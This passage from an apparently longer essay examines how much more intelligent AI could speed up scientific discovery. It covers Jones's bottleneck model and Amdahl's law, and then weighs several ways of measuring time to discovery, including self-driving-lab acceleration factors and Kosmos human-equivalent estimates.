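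Amodei offers evidence that the projects were cheap, but judging how much money matters also requires counting the cheap projects that failed. Suppose biologists run 1,000 small projects, of which 1 percent succeed, and 10 large ones, of which half succeed. The small projects produce 10 discoveries and the large ones 5, so a history of successes alone would make money look unimportant, even though each large project is fifty times as likely to succeed.

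A cheap project may also depend on expensive work that someone else paid for. Lander noted that researchers found the CRISPR sequences and worked out their function by exploring large, often public, collections of genome data. The search may have cost little, but it relied on expensive sequencing. Waldinger's result supports Amodei's view that people matter more than facilities. However, the study of laboratory disasters and the fate of Olympiad participants from poor countries suggest that talented people still need equipment and institutions.

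### From people to machines

These records cover a narrow range of ability, even at the Olympiad. Within that range there is little sign that returns run out near the top, since high scorers stood out most in the rarest achievements. But the data include nobody far beyond the best human mathematicians, so they can't show whether the returns continue at that level. They are compatible with both views raised in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*. One commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI only a little smarter than the smartest people, without explaining why progress would stop there. Another quotes Amodei's footnote, which says that AI will probably help to build stronger AI, but that decreasing marginal returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people might imagine.

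Unlike AI models, people also can't be copied. A gifted mathematician can work on only a few problems at a time, and hiring another means taking someone away from other work. Amodei's tenfold estimate mixes the effects of ability and numbers, because he imagined more researchers as well as more talented ones. Extra human researchers may also push others out. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that Soviet mathematicians who arrived in America after 1991 displaced some American ones, because universities had a limited number of posts. AI models don't need university posts, so this limit may not apply to them.

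In people, ability is correlated with training and position, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate natural talent from practice. A laboratory can swap one AI model for another and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with a human researcher's mind.

Finally, some of the gains in these records go to the winner of a race and add little for everyone else. Mathematicians award at most four Fields Medals every four years, so a person who is fifty times as likely to win one does not necessarily add fifty times as much to mathematics. The Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* records that Virginijus Siksnys's team and the team of Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna both published work on directing the CRISPR system to chosen DNA in 2012. Being first mattered a great deal to their careers, but if either team had never existed, the world would probably have had the result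 only a few months later.

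## How bottlenecks limit the gain from more intelligence

Even the most able researcher needs instruments, experiments and other people's work to make a discovery. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has modeled how much those other inputs would limit progress as machines improved. The size of this effect depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

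### Tasks, people and machines

Jones starts from an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival from a cancer, and calls its level Z. Improving it takes a fixed list of tasks, and

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ allows for research getting easier or harder as Z rises. The bottleneck parameter, θ, sets the kind of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average. If θ is 0, it is the geometric mean, and if θ is −1, the harmonic mean. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst task counts.

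Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and one improves to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5, the geometric mean to 10 and the harmonic mean to only 1.98. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so that strong tasks can't fully make up for weak ones. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of a rocket with a thousand parts and no engine, which doesn't fly however good its parts are.

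In the model, people can do every task equally well. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do only a fraction of the tasks, called the automation share. Their productivity varies from task to task, and Jones summarizes it as a single average, M. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. The laboratory can't influence wages or machine prices, and it divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

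If machines get one percent better at the tasks they already do, a laboratory can buy the same machine work for one percent less. If machines take a third of the budget, this frees a third of one percent of it, and progress rises by the same percentage because it is proportional to the budget. The short-run elasticity of progress to machine intelligence therefore equals the machine share of research spending. In American and OECD figures, labour makes up about two-thirds of that spending, but the remaining third includes buildings and materials as well as machines. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, the elasticity for AI would be about a sixth.

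Even a third overstates the gain from large improvements, because machine work takes a smaller share of the budget as it gets cheaper. With θ at −1, making machines twice as good speeds up progress by 23 percent, making them ten times as good speeds it up by 68 percent, and making them a hundred times as good barely doubles its speed.

### Infinitely good machines

Jones then asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good. With θ at −1, his formula behaves like the schedule of a project whose tasks are done one after another. A hypothetical 12-month project can show where his numbers come from. Machines do 4 months of the work and account for a third of the budget, while people do the remaining 8 months and account for the rest.

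If machines become infinitely good at what they already do, the 4 months and third of the budget they use fall to zero, leaving 8 months of human work. The freed money is enough to hire 50% more researchers, who finish the work in 5.3 months, so the project goes 2.25 times as fast.

If only half of the machine tasks improve, because no AI can replace a telescope or a particle accelerator, the laboratory saves 2 months of work and a sixth of its budget. It spends the savings on the remaining 10 months of work, which then has a fifth more money, and finishes in 8.3 months, 1.44 times as fast as before.

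Automating human tasks has a much larger effect. Suppose infinitely good machines do all of today's machine tasks and take over 25 percent of the human ones. Six months of human work remain. That work used to get half of the budget and now gets all of it, so the project takes 3 months instead of a year, which is 4 times as fast. If the machines take over 90 percent of the human tasks, 24 days of human work remain, which used to get a fifteenth of the budget. With the whole budget, the laboratory finishes the project in 1.6 days, 225 times as fast as before.

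The 225-fold gain assumes that putting fifteen times as many researchers on each remaining task would get 24 days' work done in 1.6 days. Many tasks can't be divided among that many people. If the extra researchers didn't speed up the remaining work at all, the project would still take 24 days, and the gain would be 15-fold.

Most of those researchers would also have to come from the tasks that machines had taken over, and Jones's own work suggests that they would struggle, as a statistician might in an animal laboratory. In his talk, he described a study of what he and his colleagues call the pivot penalty. The further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

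Automation also speeds up progress little unless the machines are good. Suppose machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the spending, which in the model implies that they are four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over every human task without improving, progress would go only 2.25 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent of the human tasks and became ten times as productive, progress would go 14 times as fast by the formula, still far short of 225.

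Jones uses the model to estimate what "transformative AI" would require, taking the term to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. If θ is −1, machines would have to take over roughly half of the tasks people now do, however capable the machines were. If they took over 80 percent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Amodei's datacentre of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold gain in any field where more than half of the human work must be done outside a computer.

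Smaller gains can still matter over the long run. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, about the same proportional increase as in the 1.44 example, people in 150 years would have a standard of living 50 times today's. But raising growth that much would take faster progress across most of the economy. Cheap solar cells don't make up for slow construction, so Jones expects a second round of bottlenecks when the results of different research fields combine.

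All of these multiples describe the initial change in the rate of progress. Jones cites evidence that outcomes people usually track as a growth rate, such as income per head or the power of computer chips, get harder to improve as they rise. If so, the longer-run gain from a burst of AI would be smaller than the initial gain.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Much depends on θ. The table uses Jones's formula to recalculate his four examples with weaker and stronger bottlenecks.

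| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.7 times | 1.44 times | 1.3 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.7 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 8 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 3,375 times | 225 times | 37 times |

The exact value of θ matters fairly little while people still do most of the work, but once machines do nearly everything, a modest error in θ changes the answer by a factor of ten or more.

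Jones takes his value of θ from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a production function like the one above to hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they estimated θ from differences among the researchers who contributed to a piece of work, while the model applies it to differences between machines and people. A weak co-author may limit a paper much as a slow experiment limits a project, but nobody has shown that the two effects are equally strong.

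There are also rougher ways to judge θ. If failing at one task ruins the whole project, as with the rocket, θ can't be above zero. In computer science Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a system from the speeds of its parts, is a harmonic mean, so θ is exactly −1 there. If processors share out a fraction p of a job among N of them and the rest has to run in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

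With p at 90 percent, even an unlimited number of processors makes the job only 10 times as fast.

Jones's favourite evidence is the history of cheap computation. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Regression is central to economics, yet computers haven't made economists thousands of times faster at understanding the economy. In his 2026 talk, Jones extended the argument to the whole economy, arguing that bottlenecks limit the gain from even enormous growth in one input. He said that over five decades the number of calculations a dollar buys had grown by a factor of 10^17, while total factor productivity had roughly tripled. A doubling every two years would give a factor of only about 30 million over fifty years, but that is still far more than a tripling.

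This evidence is hard to interpret because research may have been getting harder over the same decades. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites estimates that research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Steady progress might mean that computers contributed little, or that they contributed a great deal and growing difficulty cancelled it out. Jones's formula has one parameter for the strength of bottlenecks (θ) and another for the growing difficulty of research (φ), and we can't estimate them separately from a record of steady progress alone.

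### Estimating the model from benchmarks

Jones thinks AI benchmarks could supply the missing numbers. For each research task, evaluators would divide the number of correct results per dollar from an AI by the number from a person. A ratio above 1 means the AI should do the task. The proportion of tasks above 1 gives the automation share, and an average of the ratios gives the machines' overall advantage. To find θ, evaluators would then give projects more or less help on particular tasks and measure how the final result changed.

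His example is PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI models try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 parts that they could grade separately, and recorded how long people and AI models took. The best model at the time could replicate 21 percent of the work.

Benchmarks are usually scored with an ordinary average, which would give the wrong answer here because it treats a model that scores 98 percent as almost perfect. In the design of a rocket or a bridge, errors in the other 2 percent may destroy the whole structure. An average suited to research would give much more weight to failures, and would credit an AI only with the tasks that a laboratory could safely hand over to it.

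Replication is also easier to break into tasks than original research. Once someone has published a paper, the question, the method and the steps already exist. For a discovery nobody has made yet, evaluators would have to guess the steps and which of them will matter.

### What the model holds fixed

The assumption of a fixed list of tasks fits Amdahl's processors better than it fits researchers, who can replace one task with another. If a biologist tests a compound on cells in a dish instead of on animals, the change can appear in the model only as higher productivity at the old task, "test the compound". An economist could enter the correct productivity figure afterwards but could not predict it from the old list, so the model probably understates the gains over long periods.

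Jones notes that new tools may also add to the list by creating new work for people. He cites a discussion of his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. If each new instrument brings more data to interpret and more results to check, the automation share could stay flat even as AI takes over old tasks.

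Assuming fixed prices is reasonable for a single laboratory. Jones defends the assumption for research as a whole by arguing that research makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. It is less reasonable if every laboratory automates the same tasks at once and then tries to hire the same trial nurses and instrument makers. Wages for the remaining work would rise, so the money saved by automation would buy less of it.

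Like other measures based on money, the model also does not separate a cleverer AI from a cheaper copy of the old one. The elasticity of one third is therefore a return to better or cheaper machines, and only part of it is a return to intelligence in Amodei's sense.

Even so, the model can be used to predict where more intelligence will help most. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where the work is nearly all thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments. His prediction about mathematics has held up so far. Noahpinion notes that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, but that everyday routines such as driving to work and collecting a pay cheque had changed little.

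### Novelty as a bottleneck

Jones doesn't specify which tasks will resist automation. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes that they are the novel ones. In Liang's model a task consists of E decisions, and in a fraction ν of them the AI can't reliably predict what its user wants. The user has to specify those, and also check the work, correct errors and divide the task into manageable pieces. Human effort is then

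H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

where v, c and d are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. A better AI lowers the costs in the brackets, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Human effort stops growing with the size of the task only if all four terms are zero.

Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the simulations in the paper just restate them. Liang also lists ways the result could fail. An AI that learned its user's wishes during a task would need less and less instruction, and automatic tests could remove most of the checking. Mathematics already looks like an exception, because a computer can check a proof and AI models now find new ones.

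Liang also applies Amdahl's law to Amodei's estimate that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Suppose that 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 10 percent is a chain of insights that each depend on the one before, so it limits the speed-up to 10 times. A century of progress would then take ten years, the upper end of Amodei's range, but the 90 percent figure is an assumption. At 95 percent the century would take five years, and at 99 percent it would take one year.

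Faster thinking might also speed up the chain of insights. Adding more AI agents doesn't help if each step needs the result of the last, but Liang accepts that an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days. The time needed for laboratory work between steps would then limit the pace of discovery, and Liang's model leaves out that time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, which Liang mentions as a counterpoint, covers the case where people use extra processors to take on a bigger job in the same time. A laboratory with a thousand AI agents might wait just as long for its next big idea but test a thousand times as many compounds while it waits. The agents would seem to have added little if their value were measured by the time to finish one project.

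### Physical work and saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, argue that returns to intelligence level off in the economy at large for much the same reason as in research. People change the world through what the authors call effectors, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes the shovel waste fewer movements, and once it wastes none, more intelligence adds nothing. They write total output as

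Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is the output of physical work, I is the output of intelligence work and τ is the weight on the physical part. The exponent ρ plays the same role as θ in Jones's model. With equal weights, P fixed at 1 and ρ at −1, raising I from 1 to 100 raises total output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of further intelligence takes it past 2. If ρ were 0.5, so that intelligence could readily replace physical work, the same increase would raise output to about 30.

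The result therefore depends on ρ, which measures how easily intelligence can substitute for physical work. Kording and Marinescu have no direct estimate of it, so they use other economists' estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing. That is a reasonable place to start, but the value for intelligence and physical work may be quite different.

They have better evidence that the two inputs, intelligence and physical work, will grow at very different speeds. They report that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved about every 13 years. If the two inputs do complement each other, physical work is likely to be in short supply soon.

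Their evidence that returns are already falling is weaker. They point out that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners, and that researchers tested two future Nobel laureates for a study of gifted children and rejected both. But pay is a poor measure of discovery, and the rejections may reflect the limits of the IQ test more than the value of ability. Among Olympiad competitors, high scorers stood out most in the rarest mathematical achievements, the opposite of what we would expect if the benefits of ability levelled off.

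Kording and Marinescu also note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though its price fell enormously. This fits their argument and Jones's, but it is equally consistent with slow adoption. A percentage point is also a lot in a country like the United States, where income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870.

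### Tasks with a ceiling

AI can still get better at its own task when there is a bottleneck elsewhere, but the bottleneck limits how much that improvement is worth. Some sceptics doubt that AI has much room to improve at all. François Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio that cannot exceed an optimal value. No mind can extract more from a set of data than the data contain. In remarks that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but says that people can get most of these from notebooks and computers.

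The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI can beat people by as much as it does at chess in only a few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, they argue, people already perform close to the limit, and most of the remaining error is due to chance. For example, if everything that can be known a month before an election gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who picks that candidate has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events.

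That prediction can be tested, unlike most claims in this dispute. But the ceiling depends on the information available, so a better poll or laboratory instrument raises it. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that reasoning from known facts can achieve a lot in mathematics and programming, but that understanding complex systems such as economies and living bodies takes new facts, which a smarter reasoner doesn't produce by thinking. If so, many supposed ceilings on intelligence are really shortages of data, which laboratories can help reduce.

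Speed and cost can also still improve after quality reaches a ceiling. If an AI reads medical scans as well as the best radiologist and nobody could ever read them better, the return to a smarter AI is zero. But a hospital with no radiologist would still gain a great deal from the existing AI.

### Gains that don't need a smarter machine

Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right about intelligence, but gives three reasons why AI could still bring very large gains.

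Copying AI workers is the simplest option. A company can add them by building more data centres, whereas the number of people depends on the birth rate. Smith compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city. But bottlenecks limit copies too. In Jones's model, a million cheap geniuses reach the same limit as one infinitely productive machine if neither can do the remaining tasks. Smith therefore counts on robots to do the physical tasks, but Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve slowly.

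He also discusses tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across a large workforce. Smith imagines factories that record everything their workers do with sensors and smart glasses, so that AI could look for improvements and suggest experiments. This would remove a bottleneck, since rivals now need decades to build up such knowledge. But it is a thought experiment, and each suggested improvement would still need testing on the factory floor.

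Smith proposes that much of nature may follow what he calls cloud laws, patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for AI to use. His main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind it with little success, and then AI models learned to write fluently even though no one could state the rules. He suggests that plasmas, turbulent air and perhaps economies work the same way.

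Jones describes how GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, learned patterns from the known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. No chemist could have gone through so many combinations. But someone still has to make the proposed materials and find out whether they are useful. GNoME made proposing materials enormously more productive, and the bottleneck moved to making and testing them.

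Smith stresses that none of his three gains requires AI to be much smarter than a person. They would come from numbers, speed and memory. Measurements of the returns to intelligence can easily miss these gains, because comparing a more intelligent model with a less intelligent one would leave out whatever both can do simply because they are computers.

### Getting round the bottlenecks

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks limit progress in the short run, but expects intelligent systems to find ways around them over time. Jones's model can represent this only if the modeller sets how fast the automation share rises, because nothing in the equations makes smarter machines better at taking over new tasks. Kording and Marinescu describe a similar possibility, that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise ρ and postpone saturation.

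Amodei and Jones therefore disagree less than they seem to. A century of biology in 5 to 10 years is a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. With θ at −1 and Jones's other starting values, AI would have to take over between 53 and 66 percent of the research tasks that people do now, and do them at practically no cost. If machines became only ten times as productive as they are today, AI would have to take over about 81 percent of the human tasks for a tenfold speed-up and 98 percent for a twentyfold one. Amodei has to believe that biologists can move that much of their work to machines within a few years, including much of the work now done at the laboratory bench and in the clinic.

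## How time to discovery is measured

Jones's model describes progress as a rate, but patients and engineers notice when a result arrives. Time to discovery is meant to measure that. People use the term, or a similar one, for four different quantities, each of which compares research with AI to research without it.

| Quantity | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Search duration | Each candidate's chance of working, and the time per test | Expected days until the search ends |
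| Acceleration factor | Two series of experiments with the same target | How many times fewer experiments the algorithm needs |
| Human-equivalent time | An AI's output, and an estimate of how fast people work | Months of human work |
| Years of progress compressed | A record of progress with AI, and a forecast of progress without it | Years |

### Testing candidates in order

Suppose a company has 1,000 compounds, exactly one of which works, and can test one a day. In random order the search takes 500.5 days on average, because the right compound is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. Now suppose an AI ranks the compounds and has an 80 percent chance of placing the right one somewhere in the top 50. When it succeeds, the search takes 25.5 days on average. When it fails, the company tests all 50 and then works through the other 950, which takes 525.5 days on average. The overall average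 is

0.8 × 25.5 + 0.2 × 525.5 = 125.5 days

So the ranking makes the search about four times as fast on average. But half the searches would end within 32 days, so a company that reported the median instead of the mean could claim a sixteenfold gain. The 20 percent of searches in which the AI misses account for 105 of the 125.5 days in the mean, so reliability matters more than precision. Raising the AI's success rate from 80 to 90 percent would save another 50 days, while halving the shortlist to 25 compounds at the same success rate would save only 12.5.

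Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, turn this kind of search into a general model. They borrow survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machine parts last. Here it is the search that survives, until a test succeeds. A prediction, which could come from an AI or from a chemist's intuition, gives the candidate in place z of the ranking a probability q_z of working, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance that the search is still going after z tests is

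S(z) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_z)

The laboratory tests candidates in order and stops when one works, or when the next candidate's expected value is less than the cost of testing it. If the last candidate worth testing is in place m, then

chance of success = 1 − S(m)

expected number of tests = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(m − 1)

The second formula holds because the laboratory runs each test only if all the earlier ones failed.

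Suppose a drug is worth $100 million, a test costs $15 million, and three compounds have chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent. The third isn't worth testing, because its expected value is only $10 million. The company finds a drug 60 percent of the time, runs 1.5 tests on average and expects a profit of $37.5 million. A better AI might separate the compounds more sharply, with chances of 58, 12 and 10 percent, so that only the first is worth testing. The average search is then a third shorter and the expected profit rises to $43 million, but the chance of finding a drug falls to 58 percent. Agrawal and his co-authors note that a better prediction can lead a company to test either more candidates or fewer, so faster searches don't always produce more discoveries.

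The basic model treats all successes as equally valuable. When they aren't, the best search may not be the quickest. Suppose compound A has a 10 percent chance of being worth $100 million, compound B has a 50 percent chance of being worth $20 million, a test costs $1 million, and the company can use only one drug. Both compounds have an expected value of $10 million. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that the company should test A first, because a success with A ends the search, while A would still be worth testing after a success with B. This order usually means a longer wait for the first success. The company may also test some unpromising compounds to collect data for the AI, which slows this search and speeds up later ones.

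The time that a ranking saves depends on how good the AI is, but also heavily on how many tests the laboratory can run at once. At 50 tests a day, the random search takes 10.5 days and the ranked search takes 3. At 1,000 tests a day, both take one day, and the AI saves only money. Agrawal and colleagues find that laboratories have more reason to test many candidates side by side when tests are slow, and to test them one after another, stopping at the first success, when tests are fast.

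Ranking compounds can help only if something about them predicts which will work. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares innovation to exploring a landscape in which each point is a possible design, and distinguishes three types.

- In a random landscape, each point is independent of the others, so no ranking could beat 500.5 days. Cunningham's examples include discovering new viruses and planets.
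- In a rugged landscape, neighbouring points resemble each other but distant ones don't. A simple extrapolation from the nearest results is enough, so extra intelligence adds little.
- In a regular landscape, a deeper pattern connects distant points, and a better reasoner can learn more from the same results. Cunningham puts protein folding and the discovery of candidate drugs here.

Researchers may not know which type of landscape they are searching. If an AI's ranking does no better than chance, the landscape may be random, or the AI may have missed a pattern that a better AI would find. One such result is therefore weak evidence that the returns to intelligence in a field are low.

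### Counting experiments in automated laboratories

Self-driving laboratories provide real data on searches like these. An algorithm chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. The aim is usually to make some property of a material as good as possible. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much these laboratories gain over a reference method, such as choosing experiments at random. They use two measures:

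acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the algorithm needs

enhancement factor = the algorithm's best result after n experiments ÷ the reference method's best result after n experiments

Suppose an algorithm takes 20 experiments to make a solar cell with an efficiency of 18 percent. Random search reaches 15 percent after 20 experiments and needs 120 to reach 18 percent. The acceleration factor is 120/20, or 6, and the enhancement factor is 18/15, or 1.2.

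In the published studies, acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be larger when the recipe had more variables, probably because each added variable multiplies the combinations that random search must cover. Peak enhancement factors ranged from 1.1 to 23, with no typical value. Enhancement peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declined as random search caught up. The order of experiments makes little difference if a laboratory is going to test most of the possibilities anyway.

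The two factors can give very different impressions of the same laboratory. One robot searched for tough structures with a design known as a crossed barrel. It needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search, but its enhancement factor was only 1.2. The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the typical one, so when most designs are nearly as good as the best, even a perfect search adds little.

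Acceleration factors also depend on the target. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result, and 56 when it was the algorithm's best result within a time budget. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory that sets its target after seeing the results can pick one that makes it look faster.

The acceleration factor also depends on the reference method. Most studies compared the algorithm with random search, which is convenient because its average performance is easy to predict, but few chemists would plan their work that way. Only two of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list involve people, and both are 1.3. One compares a person with random search, not with a learning algorithm. The other comes from a task with a single variable, temperature, where human intuition works well. The median of 6 is therefore not an estimate of how much faster AI makes a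 chemist, though two cases are too few to show that AI barely beats chemists.

The review's best comparison with humans tested an algorithm against 50 expert chemists searching for the reaction conditions with the highest yield. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, so a test that stopped there would have favoured them. By the fifteenth experiment, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

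Finally, the acceleration factor measures savings in experiments, not in days. A laboratory that needs six times fewer experiments may finish 60 times sooner if its robots also do ten times as many per day, or no sooner at all if building the robots takes longer than the experiments would have. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) describes a chemistry robot that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a person who spends half a day on each. Most of that gain came from handling 16 samples at a time and running overnight, so it is a return to extra labor rather than to intelligence.

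### Asking people how long it would have taken

Researchers can estimate the human-equivalent time of an AI's analysis or report, which is how long skilled people would need to produce the same output. They can do this even though there may be no list of candidates to search or series of experiments to count. A much-discussed example is Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific. A researcher gives it a dataset and a question, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, estimated its human-equivalent time in two ways.

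One estimate of the human time equivalent to a Kosmos run is based on task counts. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. If an expert needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, this work would take 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. More than half of that time is reading. The method measures what Kosmos did, which may be far more than a person would have needed to do. A specialist who knows the field might reach the same finding after reading 50 papers. If Kosmos read 3,000 papers to reach the same conclusion, it would be less efficient, but its human-equivalent time would rise to 6.2 months.

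For the other estimate, they asked seven academic groups that had collaborated with them. Each group first recalled a similar claim from its own research and how long it had taken once the group had the data. After reading the Kosmos report, the group listed the findings it considered valuable and rated them for novelty and depth of reasoning. It also estimated how long it would take to produce such findings without AI tools if it received the data on 1 January, and how many full-time staff it would need. The time estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* reports this as users' estimate that Kosmos can do in one day what would take them six months.

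Starting with a real project from the group's own past was a sensible precaution, because people often underestimate how long their work takes. Several problems remain:

- With only seven answers, the margin of error is wide. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 8 months, and it allows for chance but not for bias.
- The respondents were collaborators, who may have been more enthusiastic than other scientists.
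- They made their estimates after seeing the findings. A finding can look obvious once someone has explained it, which would make the estimate too short. A long and polished report can also make it seem like more work than it was.
- Calendar time is different from working time. Six months with one and a half staff is nine months of work, while six months that include teaching and waiting for colleagues may be only two.
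- The comparison is with a laboratory that uses no AI. One that already had other AI tools would save less.

Even an accurate estimate of how long researchers would need to make a discovery does not measure how much sooner it was made. Of the seven discoveries in Mitchener and colleagues' paper, three reproduced findings that human researchers had already made, though Kosmos had not seen their manuscripts. Each finding might well have taken the researchers six months, but Kosmos did not bring it about any earlier. Reproducing these findings was a good test of what Kosmos can do, and the other four discoveries did add something new.

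The questionnaire also counts time only from when the data are ready. For one of the new discoveries, about why certain neurons are vulnerable in old age, Kosmos used data from mice up to 28 months old. Faster analysis could not have shortened the time the mice took to age.

Running Kosmos for longer had diminishing returns. The groups' estimates of human-equivalent time roughly doubled as the number of cycles in a run quadrupled from five to twenty, which implies an elasticity of about one half. This is the return to running the same system for longer, not to making it more intelligent.

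Human-equivalent times often lead to claims of very large speedups. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI that wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, 75 to 300 times as fast as a human editor, who would take 10 to 40 hours. They estimate the effect of such speedups on a whole project with a formula like Amdahl's law, in which AI shortens some of the time and leaves the rest unchanged. Their hypothetical 36-month project consists of 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. If AI made the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and changed nothing else, the project would take 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If it also made the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months, and the share spent on biological waiting would rise from 8 percent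 to 83 percent.

They asked eight senior biomedical researchers, whose own projects had lasted 72 months on average, about these speeds. Seven thought the 25-fold figure for carrying out experiments was too high. The group was small and the researchers were judging technology that doesn't exist yet, but they had complete projects in mind.

The measured time also depends on the end date chosen. Hebenstreit and his co-authors cite an average of 199 days between a paper's first appearance online and its publication in a journal. In the 3.6-month project, that wait would be longer than the research. Whether to count it depends on who will use the result, since a rival laboratory can use a preprint the same day, while a doctor may wait for the journal.

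### A century in a decade

The most ambitious measure covers a whole field. Amodei predicts that powerful AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The 50 to 100 years refer to "the progress that human biologists would have achieved", as quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay. The 5 to 10 years start once powerful AI exists, so they exclude the time it takes to build it.

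To test the prediction, someone would need to know what biologists would have discovered without powerful AI. Suppose that AI helps biologists make 100 major discoveries in ten years. Amodei puts the current rate at about one a year, so this looks like a century of progress. But the answer changes if the rate without AI would not have stayed constant:

| Yearly change in the rate without AI | Time to make the same 100 discoveries without AI |
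|---|---|
| 3% faster each year | 47 years |
| No change | 100 years |
| 0.5% slower each year | 138 years |
| 3% slower each year | Never |

In the last case, the discoveries would never total more than about 33, however long people kept going. All four rows describe the same ten years of AI-assisted research and differ only in the forecast. Whether AI compressed half a century or an unlimited amount of time therefore depends on modest assumptions about a world that nobody will observe.

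Forecasters also have to specify how much AI the biologists in the forecast may use. Systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already help biologists. If the forecast assumes that such tools steadily improve, its biologists get further by 2100, so powerful AI has compressed fewer years of progress.

Discoveries may also arrive in a different order. Powerful AI might produce a gene therapy that people would not have found until 2090, but not the results of a 30-year diet study that would otherwise have ended in 2060. Biology would then be ahead of where it would have been without powerful AI in some areas and behind in others, so no single number of years would describe the difference.

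Still, the measure can express a real disagreement about speed. In another passage of the essay, which Lockwood quotes with full agreement in his notes on it, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one. The two rates are similar, 100 to 200 years of progress per year against 100, so a simple speed-up factor would not distinguish them. Amodei doubts that so much could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for others to finish.

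### What the four measures miss

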